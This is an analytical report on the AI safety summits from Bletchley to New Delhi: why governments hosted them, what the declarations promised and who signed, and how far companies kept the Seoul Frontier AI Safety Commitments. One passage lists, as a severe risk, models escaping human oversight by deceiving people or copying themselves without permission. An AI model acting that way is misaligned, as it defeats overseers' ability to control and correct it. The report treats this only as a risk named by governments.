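Britain did not pass a law on developing frontier AI. Just before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would "not rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws about something they did not yet understand. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave dangers and done nothing binding about them.

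Labour won the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle became technology secretary and found the job harder than he had suggested in opposition. He said the companies he dealt with were "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation", and called for humility. Ritchie and colleagues think the government may have held back because it feared losing American investment. TIME also says ministers had an incentive not to antagonise companies that could expand or withdraw an industry the economy needed.

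The British government asked Clifford, the organiser of the safety summit, to write its plan for AI and growth, and accepted nearly all of his 50 recommendations. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported a partnership under which Anthropic would help to transform British public services. Officials were now asking one of the developers they tested to become a supplier as well. By late 2026 Britain still had no dedicated law on frontier AI, though it planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human control of the technology.

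One defence of the delay is that strict rules can drive developers out of a small market, and that the institute needed good relations with developers to get access to their models. But almost any government could use the same argument to avoid legislating. The case also shows that the aims can conflict, because investment gave ministers something to lose if they pressed the developers too hard.

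### South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In April 2024, six weeks before the Seoul summit, his government announced plans to invest 9.4 trillion won, then about $7 billion, in AI and the chips that run it by 2027. Hosting suited this ambition because South Korea needed other countries to see it alongside the two leading AI powers. Yoon had also promoted South Korea as a country that could write rules for technology, and his government had published a Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit.

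Two Korean companies, Samsung and Naver, were among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. Naver builds large language models in Korean and is central to the country's hopes for sovereign AI. By signing alongside OpenAI and Google, it could present itself as a frontier developer, regardless of how its models compared with theirs in size.

Unlike Britain, South Korea passed a broad AI law after its summit. Parliament approved it in December 2024, a month after the country opened an AI safety institute, and it took effect in January 2026. The law sets safety requirements for the largest models, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The summit was not the only cause, since legislators had been debating AI bills for years, and the law also aims to promote the industry. Yoon gained little, and he lost office in April 2025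 after declaring martial law the previous December.

### France

Britain expected the summits after its own to remain focused on safety. Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that South Korea and France had agreed to host "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit", though he added that the content would be up to them. France then broadened the programme and focused the public side of the event on what it could offer investors.

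On the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. He compared it to Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of American data centres that Trump had promoted the month before. The two plans are similar in size relative to population, at roughly $1,600 per person in France and $1,500 in the United States. Both totals measure promised investment rather than what the companies had actually spent.

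Most of the French total was private and foreign money for data centres. The UAE offered between €30 billion and €50 billion for a large computing campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield offered €20 billion. Investors already had good reasons to choose France, because its nuclear power stations produce plenty of low-carbon electricity for data centres. The summit probably influenced when they announced their plans more than whether they made them.

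Three months later, at his annual conference for foreign investors, Macron announced €37 billion of investment across all industries. About €17 billion of that was for projects from the AI summit that investors had now confirmed. This was progress, since confirmed projects are firmer than intentions, but adding the two totals would count that €17 billion twice.

France also used the summit to promote Mistral, the only European developer near the frontier. In a television interview, Macron urged viewers to download its chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. Mistral announced plans for its own data centre south of Paris. Seven months later it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The investment gave Mistral a major European shareholder, but the company still trains its models on American chips.

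The summit raised over 200 times as much for data centres as for AI in the public interest. A new public interest foundation called Current AI started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies, including Google, and hoped to reach $2.5 billion in five years. The initial sum was a little less than the €500 million that the summit's organiser had wanted.

### India

India wanted the New Delhi summit to serve all four aims. Chatham House described it as "a monument to India's AI ambitions", with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's face on posters every few hundred metres. One slogan referred to India's "double AI: Artificial Intelligence and Aspirational India".

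India's reasons for hosting were partly defensive. Its large technology sector earns much of its money by doing office work and software maintenance for foreign companies, and AI can now automate a lot of that work. The government therefore has to find new sources of growth as well as prestige. By presenting itself as a leader of the Global South, India could offer other developing countries an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers, and Indian companies could hope to find customers there. Indian officials stressed practical uses in health, energy and education, which suit poorer countries better than a debate about frontier models.

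India used the summit to show its work on sovereign AI, including government-backed models trained on Indian data and hosted on an Indian cloud. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, presented two language models. The summit publicised these projects but did not fund them, as the government had already set up a national programme in March 2024 to pay for computing and local models. Sarvam trained its models on chips from Nvidia, an American company, so a foreign government could still cut off the supply.

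India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the total pledged for infrastructure at more than $250 billion. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, pledged about $110 billion over seven years, and its rival Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. American companies had made their main pledges before the summit. Google pledged $15 billion in October 2025, and in December Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, though Amazon's sum covered all its Indian businesses. The American companies may have timed these announcements with the summit in mind, but they were also competing for a very large market.

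India found it harder to act as a go-between for Washington and Beijing. It was due to host a summit of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, later in 2026, and Chatham House thought it might also receive visits from the American and Chinese leaders. Yet India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, while the AI summit was still running. This gave China less reason to treat India as a go-between, even though a go-between doesn't have to be neutral. The summit may have helped India's relations with Washington more than its position between the two powers.

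### Switzerland and the UAE

Switzerland has long brought other countries together. Geneva is home to the European headquarters of the United Nations and dozens of other international bodies, and a summit helps keep the city useful as a meeting place when several of those bodies are short of money. The Swiss also have a practical reason to want the leading AI powers to know them better. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration left Switzerland off a list of 18 close partners that could buy advanced AI chips without limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, but the Swiss had seen that neutrality doesn't guarantee access to chips.

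In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with published training data. It is much less capable than the leading models, but it gives Switzerland its own example to cite when arguing for trustworthy AI.

The UAE starts with more money than any earlier host and needs foreign technology more than foreign investment. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, it announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The campus needs American chips, which the American government can refuse to license. Hosting in 2028 should help the UAE show Washington that it is a reliable partner, and show everyone else that it does more than buy technology. Governments can also raise their profile at summits they don't host, as the UAE did when its pledge in Paris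 bought it a prominent place there.

### How much of the money was new

The investment total announced at a summit can combine public budgets, company plans and hoped-for investment, and governments have an interest in adding these together. To judge a total, it helps to know who is paying, when they first announced the money, how long they have to spend it and whether anyone has started building.

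| Country | Sum | First announced | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million for the taskforce | Before the summit | Public money |
| South Korea | 9.4 trillion won by 2027 | Six weeks before | Government plan |
| France | €109 billion | On the eve of the summit | Mostly private pledges |
| India | $67.5 billion from Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Two to four months before | Company plans, not all for AI |
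| India | $210 billion from Reliance and Adani | During the summit | Company plans lasting seven years or more |

Britain's sum is the smallest in the table and the most clearly spent. The government used it to hire staff and test models, and Mian told MPs that it would maintain the same level of funding until the end of the decade. The largest sum is the least certain, because a company's plans could change before 2035.

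At the Paris summit, the European Commission also announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. About €150 billion of that was a target that companies and investors had set for themselves, and the Commission said its own first contributions would come from existing EU programmes. Moving money to AI from elsewhere in a budget can be sensible, but it doesn't increase total spending.

Even when an investment is new and the money has been spent, the summit may have done little to attract it. Companies like to announce investments alongside a head of government, so a summit can gather a year's announcements into a single week. To show that its summit attracted the money, a host would need to identify an investor that had been choosing between two countries and changed its decision because of the meeting, which none of the governments has done.

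### Concern about risk as a rival explanation

Hosts may have acted mainly because they were worried about AI. If AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon, that would be reason enough for a prime minister to want a meeting about it, even with no prospect of gaining a data centre. This explanation is worth testing properly, because people often assume that politicians who talk about safety must have another motive.

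Most of what host governments say could reflect either concern about AI or a desire for standing, since a government seeking standing would also express concern. Their actions are more informative when they involve some sacrifice or risk. A worried government would pass a law even if some companies might leave, or keep an awkward subject on the programme even if a powerful guest objected. It would keep funding safety work after the summit had moved to another country, and it would be content for another government to host as long as the summit took place. A government mainly seeking standing would avoid these sacrifices and lose interest once its turn as host was over.

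By these measures, Britain's worry about AI was sincere, up to a point. Sunak raised the risks in private, if TIME's sources are right, and kept raising them in public even though his most important ally emphasised other concerns. On the eve of Bletchley, ITPro Today contrasted his warning that humanity could lose control of AI with the White House's focus on bias, jobs and national security. He also assigned safety work to a taskforce meant partly for sovereign AI. If he had only wanted publicity, he could have held an easier summit about growth and cures for cancer. Britain also kept funding its institute under a new government, after other countries had taken over the summits.

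However, neither Sunak nor his successor was willing to accept the drawbacks of a binding law. Safety was also a shrewd choice of subject for a country that couldn't compete on the size of its models, much as the Lords committee had argued about ethics. Britain seems to have chosen the agenda mainly out of concern about risk, and to have been so keen to host mainly because it wanted standing. These motives reinforced each other until regulation threatened investment, at which point the government usually favoured investment.

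The British evidence is limited because people who describe a meeting months later tend to remember their own part favourably, and ministers write speeches for an audience. Cabinet papers and private advice would be more reliable, particularly if they recorded what ministers expected to gain and which options they rejected. Britain normally opens such records after 20 years, so the main papers on Bletchley may not appear until the 2040s.

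South Korea, a less familiar case, gives fairly good evidence of sincere concern about safety, because it put safety duties into law while trying to catch up with the leading AI countries. France and India better fit the explanation that hosts wanted to improve their own position. France agreed to host a safety summit but made investment its main public message, and India never presented severe risk as its main reason for hosting. Their leaders may still have been privately worried about AI. For a government such as India's, the possible loss of millions of office jobs to foreign software was also a serious danger, and building a domestic industry was a direct response to it.

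## What signing or refusing a declaration means

Few governments will host an AI summit. For the rest, the most visible choice at a summit is whether to sign the declaration.

Unlike these non-binding declarations, a treaty creates legal duties. Parliaments usually approve a treaty before it takes effect, and a state that breaks one may face a claim in court or find that the other parties stop complying too. Lawyers express treaty duties with the verb "shall". None of the summit declarations contains that word, and the governments "resolve", "aim" or "recognise" instead.

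A joint statement has no more legal force than a declaration, but it normally belongs to a fixed set of governments, often only two, that agree on the full wording together. A summit declaration is open to any government that will accept the host's text, even a year later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration. Titles don't reliably distinguish the two, since the Paris declaration is officially a "Statement". A company pledge, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, comes from the firm that controls the model. Ministers can encourage a firm to make a pledge, but signing a declaration doesn't commit the firm to one.

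"Signing" a summit declaration is a loose term that means a government agrees to be listed in it. The Bletchley text lists "countries represented", the Paris text lists "signatory countries" and the New Delhi text lists "endorsing countries".

### What a signature can do without legal force

A signature records what a government has accepted, so the next negotiation can start from there. In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. A diplomat from a third country could then quote the declaration to either of them instead of arguing the point again.

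Signatures are also useful inside governments. An official in Manila who wants money for a team to test AI models can show the finance ministry that the Philippines agreed at Bletchley to develop this kind of public expertise. That makes the request look less like one official's personal idea, though the declaration doesn't oblige the ministry to fund it.

Finally, a signature can make it harder to change course, because a government that does the opposite of what it signed is easy to accuse of hypocrisy. The American record suggests that this pressure is weak after an election, when new leaders can often win support by abandoning a rival's commitments. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The Trump administration then refused to sign in Paris and replaced the country's AI safety institute, and its predecessor's signatures do not seem to have slowed it down.

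### What the governments promised

The Bletchley declaration, in the UK government's copy, is strongest where it describes the danger. Its signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The signatories themselves resolved to study the risks together, build national policies based on those risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024, which was the only commitment with a date. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, which left each government to judge how much to do.

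The governments at Seoul wrote more detailed texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together. Leaders of ten countries and the EU supported the creation of AI safety institutes and said they wanted to link them in a network. Ministers from a larger group defined severe risks with unusual precision, including models that give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

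The ministers also planned to work out thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. This plan is the closest any of the declarations comes to a checkable promise about frontier AI, because it has both a specific output and a deadline.

In Paris the governments moved on to other projects. Their declaration lists six priorities, including access to AI, the future of work and sustainability (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Some governments founded a platform for public interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use. Climate Action reported that the International Energy Agency planned to open the observatory that April. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue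 on AI at the United Nations. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they pledged to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", which are broadly risks from misinformation.

The New Delhi declaration contains the fewest promises. Its signatories "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of principles. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging it without necessarily approving of it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration's text of about 900 words and not at all in the Bletchley declaration.

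### Who signed

| Text | United States | China | Britain | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU is the only one of the five with its name on every text. A "No" can mean that a government refused to sign or that it didn't take part. India and China were not in the small group of leaders who met at Seoul, so neither refused the leaders' declaration. China's absence from the ministers' statement looks more deliberate, because Velasco and colleagues count it among the participants that day. But Brazil and Ireland, which had also been at Bletchley, are missing from that statement too, and the documents don't explain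 any of the three absences. In Paris, the United States and Britain publicly refused to sign.

The New Delhi total took several days to settle. The National (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations when India released the text. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which quotes the Indian government. That brought the total to 91, made up of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas.

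The official list posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not the last two. It includes both the United States and China. The equivalent list for Paris has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, though Climate Action counted 61 countries, perhaps because some joined late.

### The refusal in Paris

The American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke on the second morning of the Paris summit, 11 February 2025. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the other leaders, but about AI opportunity. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, made four main points:

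- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship.
- The administration would support AI that created jobs and made workers more productive.

Vance spent much of the speech complaining about Europe. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and its data protection law, which he said burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies. His most quoted line, printed in *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing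 about safety".

He also argued that buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. He didn't name a country, but listeners widely took this to mean China, which signed the Paris statement.

The United States government did not immediately explain why it refused to sign, according to Reuters, so Vance's speech is the best available guide to its reasons. American officials had reportedly questioned the wording of the statement, which refers to sustainable and inclusive AI.

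The British government agreed with much of the statement but did not sign because it felt that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security. It had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. A spokesman for the prime minister's office denied that the government was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US" in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated both objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

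The American and British governments refused the same text "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The Americans disliked regulation, while the British complained that the text was too vague. But BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to identify anything in the text that the British government disagreed with.

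A year after refusing to sign the Paris declaration, Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "governance" and identifies no security threats. If vagueness on governance and security was the decisive objection in Paris, Britain had at least as much reason to refuse in New Delhi. The obvious difference is that the United States also signed in New Delhi. Britain's official reasons for refusing in Paris therefore look incomplete, though this doesn't prove that it refused to please Washington. Ministers may simply have decided that another refusal was not worth the trouble.

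President Macron replied mildly in his closing speech, after Vance had left. He agreed with cutting red tape but argued that people would need some regulation to trust AI. The day before, he had already called on the EU to simplify its rules and "resynchronise" with the rest of the world, so agreeing on red tape conceded little. France published the statement without the American and British signatures.

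The British fact-checking charity Full Fact was blunter, arguing in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of precautionary European regulation.

### What Washington told the New Delhi summit

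Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation to New Delhi. On Friday 20 February 2026, while delegates were waiting for the declaration, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI policy had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralised control would hold the technology back.

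Kratsios took a harder line than Vance, who had wanted international rules that would encourage AI instead of strangling it. Kratsios welcomed the summits' change of emphasis from safety to impact but suspected that it was mostly "cosmetic". He complained that the UN's dialogue on AI and similar forums kept up an atmosphere of fear, and he described climate and equity as obsessions that served as excuses for bureaucracy. But he accepted the need for rules at home, including protection for children and intellectual property.

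Kratsios offered American technology as an alternative to global governance. Countries could buy American chips, data centres and models and adapt them to their own languages. The US government would help pay through its development banks, and a new branch of the Peace Corps, its overseas volunteer service, would help install the technology. Kratsios called this "real AI sovereignty" and promised that buyers would own what American companies built abroad. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic cut foreign customers off from two American models. The order did not strictly break his promise, because those models ran on Anthropic's own systems, but it gave buyers a reason to read the terms carefully.

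Kratsios also warned governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". India released the declaration late the next day (Fortune, 2026), and the United States was among the signatories. Brookings thought the US endorsement was noteworthy after the country's refusal to sign in Paris.

Differences between the two texts are a likely explanation. The Paris statement includes human rights, gender equality, sustainability and a commitment to the UN dialogue. The New Delhi declaration includes none of these, and it twice promises respect for national sovereignty or national laws. An administration that rejects global governance could sign the New Delhi declaration without contradicting itself, because it sets up no such governance.

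By contrast, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement of the same document as a way of "strengthening global AI governance". Two of the most powerful signatories thus signed the same text after publicly disagreeing, within a day of each other, about whether global AI governance was a good idea.

### Whether signing gives a government a voice

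Rwanda has endorsed every declaration open to it: Bletchley, the ministers' statement at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. It has gained a little from this. The Paris statement lists a summit in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, among the next "milestones" for AI, which was useful publicity for a country that wants to be an African centre for the technology. Rwandan officials may have asked for the mention, though the French could have added it themselves. Nothing in the texts suggests that a developer or a leading power changed its plans because of Rwanda.

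Singapore has signed all five texts, including the leaders' declaration at Seoul. But it took part in the small meeting on model testing at Bletchley before it had signed anything beyond the first declaration, so its signatures look more like a result of its access than the cause. Signing everything can also weaken a government's bargaining position, because a host that knows a delegation will accept any text has no need to change the text to win that delegation's support.

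The United States got more attention by refusing to sign the Paris statement, and its refusal became the main news about the document. The next host, India, produced a text that avoided most of the language the US administration disliked. India had its own reasons to write about access and growth, so we can't credit the refusal with all of that. Still, a host that wanted an American signature now knew that Washington was willing to withhold it. As Hirschman argued about exit, people listen more carefully to a member who might leave.

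A refusal only works this way for a government that others badly want to include. Britain turned down the same text on the same day, but it drew criticism at home and won no visible concession from France. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list. They may have objected to the text or sent nobody with authority to endorse it. Their absence attracted far less notice than the American one had.

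The New Delhi declaration also shows how little a text may contain if nearly every government can sign it. Its endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and the United States and China. Governments at war, or close to it, can agree on a text about AI only if it avoids what divides them. Getting them all to endorse it was a diplomatic success for India, but nothing in the declaration helps a government that wants something from a frontier developer.

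The declaration is slightly more useful to a government that mainly wants access to AI. A minister from Nepal, which signed, could remind an American official that both countries recognised the importance of affordable AI resources. The official could answer that the United States had only taken note of a voluntary framework. Nepal would still need to find the money for the chips.

### The cheap-talk objection

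Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can enforce. The objection to summit declarations is that we can't use such promises to predict what governments will do, because a government will sign whether or not it means to keep its word.

A signature reveals little about whether a government intends to act on a declaration unless many of the governments that don't intend to act refuse to sign. Suppose 100 governments attend a summit and 50 of them intend to act. If signing has no downside, all 100 sign, and the chance that any given signatory is sincere is 50%, the same as before anyone signed. If signing has enough of a downside for insincere governments that five of them refuse, 50 of the 95 signatories are sincere, and the chance rises only to about 53%. If 30 refuse, it rises to about 71%.

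The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that "cheap talk", meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for lying, can still convey information when the interests of speaker and listener are close enough. Two safety institutes that both want better tests for dangerous models gain nothing by misleading each other about their plans, so a statement of intent may be enough to get them working together. The Seoul leaders' text on linking their institutes therefore has a better chance of working than a general promise of restraint by governments whose companies are competing with each other.

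Defenders of declarations can also point to the refusals. If signing in Paris had no consequences, Britain would have signed and avoided the bad press. Governments that signed also treated the words as though they mattered. The Council of the European Union recorded that the EU had to extend its vote on the Paris statement twice before all the member states approved it on 6 February 2025. Italy put its reservation about a single project into the minutes.

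This answers the claim that governments lose nothing by signing, but it leaves open what they lose. Signing in Paris would probably have harmed the Trump administration politically, because it would have meant endorsing language about inclusion, sustainability and the UN that the administration opposed at home, even if it never had to act on it. Other governments could learn a good deal from the refusal about the administration's attitude to AI policy, but nothing about whether the 58 countries that signed would keep their promises.

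A government that refuses to sign a declaration does not always care less about AI safety than those that sign. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement while running one of the world's best-funded bodies for testing frontier models, and many of the signatories had no such body.

A declaration would reveal more about its signatories if they had to commit to something specific by a certain date, as the Seoul ministers did with their thresholds. Fewer governments would sign, though, and hosts have so far preferred more signatories. The number rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 89 in New Delhi.

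## What outlasts the summits

Governments promise little in summit declarations, so the summits' influence shows better in what companies and officials did afterwards. Three results have lasted long enough to judge: the safety promises that AI companies made at Seoul, the government institutes that test AI models, and a regular scientific report on AI risks. All three date from Bletchley or Seoul, when the summits were still small.

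Nobody can know for certain what companies would have done in 2024 without the Seoul summit, but dates and comparisons help. If a company had a safety policy before the summit, the summit did not cause it. If several companies without policies published them just before a summit deadline, the deadline probably influenced them. It also helps to compare companies that signed with those that never did, and to check whether other pressures, such as a new law, could have had the same effect.

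### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. By February 2025, Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China had also joined, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

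The text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, for example when a model could help a novice make a biological weapon;
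- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't;
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit in February 2025;
- tell the public how it was keeping these promises, and how governments and other outsiders took part in its risk assessments, if they did.

This is much more specific than anything the governments promised in their declarations, and it comes from the firms that control the models. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and faces no penalty for getting this wrong.

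The commitments also favour some governments over others. A company should take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and share details with them that are too sensitive to publish. The home government is that of the country where the company is headquartered, which is the United States for OpenAI and the UAE for G42. None of the 20 companies is headquartered in Kenya or Chile, so officials there can see only what is public unless a company chooses to tell them more.

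### How far the companies kept their word

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows which companies have published a framework. Combined with the record of who had one before Seoul, it gives four groups:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a detailed policy before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published a first framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
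| Published something related, but no framework for severe risks across its frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework listed | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names the three companies in the top row. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's policy to September 2023, two months before even the Bletchley summit. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul commitments drew on these existing policies. The Seoul summit therefore asked the leading developers for something they had already decided to do, although Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the summit opened and may have hurried to finish it in time.

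The nine companies in the second row are better evidence that the summits had an effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on the 10th. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

Signing seems to have made no difference in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Neither had DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed. The same paper counts eight of 20 companies that broke the promise to publish. Others count six, and the difference is whether IBM and Samsung are included. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no public framework in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

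Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, checked the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and found that most had not kept every part of the promise.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, published a fuller audit that December. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored the 12 published frameworks on each from 0 to 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. The median total was 18%. Anthropic came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%.

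The standard was demanding, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. A company that copied the best company's practice on each criterion would still have scored only 54%. But that is three times the median, so most companies could have done far better with methods already in use. The audit covers only what the companies wrote down, so a careless company with a long document might outscore a careful one with a brief document. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

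The thresholds, which were central to the Seoul promise, are among the weakest parts of the frameworks. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often relied on words nobody can measure, such as "severe". Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

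Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking ability. xAI published the final framework the following month without those thresholds.

Larger developers have retreated too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it has reason to judge these changes harshly, but the Seoul text contains no exception for competition. The text lets companies change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why, so it is hard to prove that any one revision broke the promise.

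Such a record is fairly normal for voluntary promises about AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The American government obtained those promises without an international summit, so companies would probably have kept making pledges of some kind even if the Seoul meeting had never happened.

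### The complaint against Google DeepMind

In August 2025, British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Press reports put their number at 60, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK, which organised the letter, campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

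The complaint concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, 22 days later the company published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. It added details of specific tests on 28 April. Google had called the release "experimental" and said it had already run safety tests, but within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

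The politicians argued that a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google DeepMind to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which government agencies and other outsiders tested each model and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company also told TIME that it had given the model to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, only after releasing it to the public.

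Both Google and its critics can cite the Seoul text. It sets no date for publishing test results and calls for outside testing only "as appropriate", so Google could say that a late report and a late test were both allowed. But Google had also promised to explain how governments took part in its assessments, and it didn't do so when journalists first asked about this model. In response to the complaint, Google confirmed the British institute's role and named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. That was a small gain, but the politicians would have had less to complain about if Google had never signed anything.

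They also had the advantage of living in the same country as the company. PauseAI UK's director said that other developers had apparently broken their promises too, and that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London. A member of Kenya's parliament could quote the same commitments to the same company, but would probably get less attention.

### From voluntary promises to law

Some of the promises now have legal counterparts. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Velasco and colleagues say the summits' commitments provided a base for the code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it,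 xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

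These laws would probably exist in some form without the Seoul summit. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the summit, and California's legislature was already considering a bill that would have required safety protocols for the largest models. The summit more likely influenced the form of the rules. By the time officials wrote the details, a dozen companies had published roughly similar safety frameworks, so it was difficult for the industry to argue that such frameworks were impractical.

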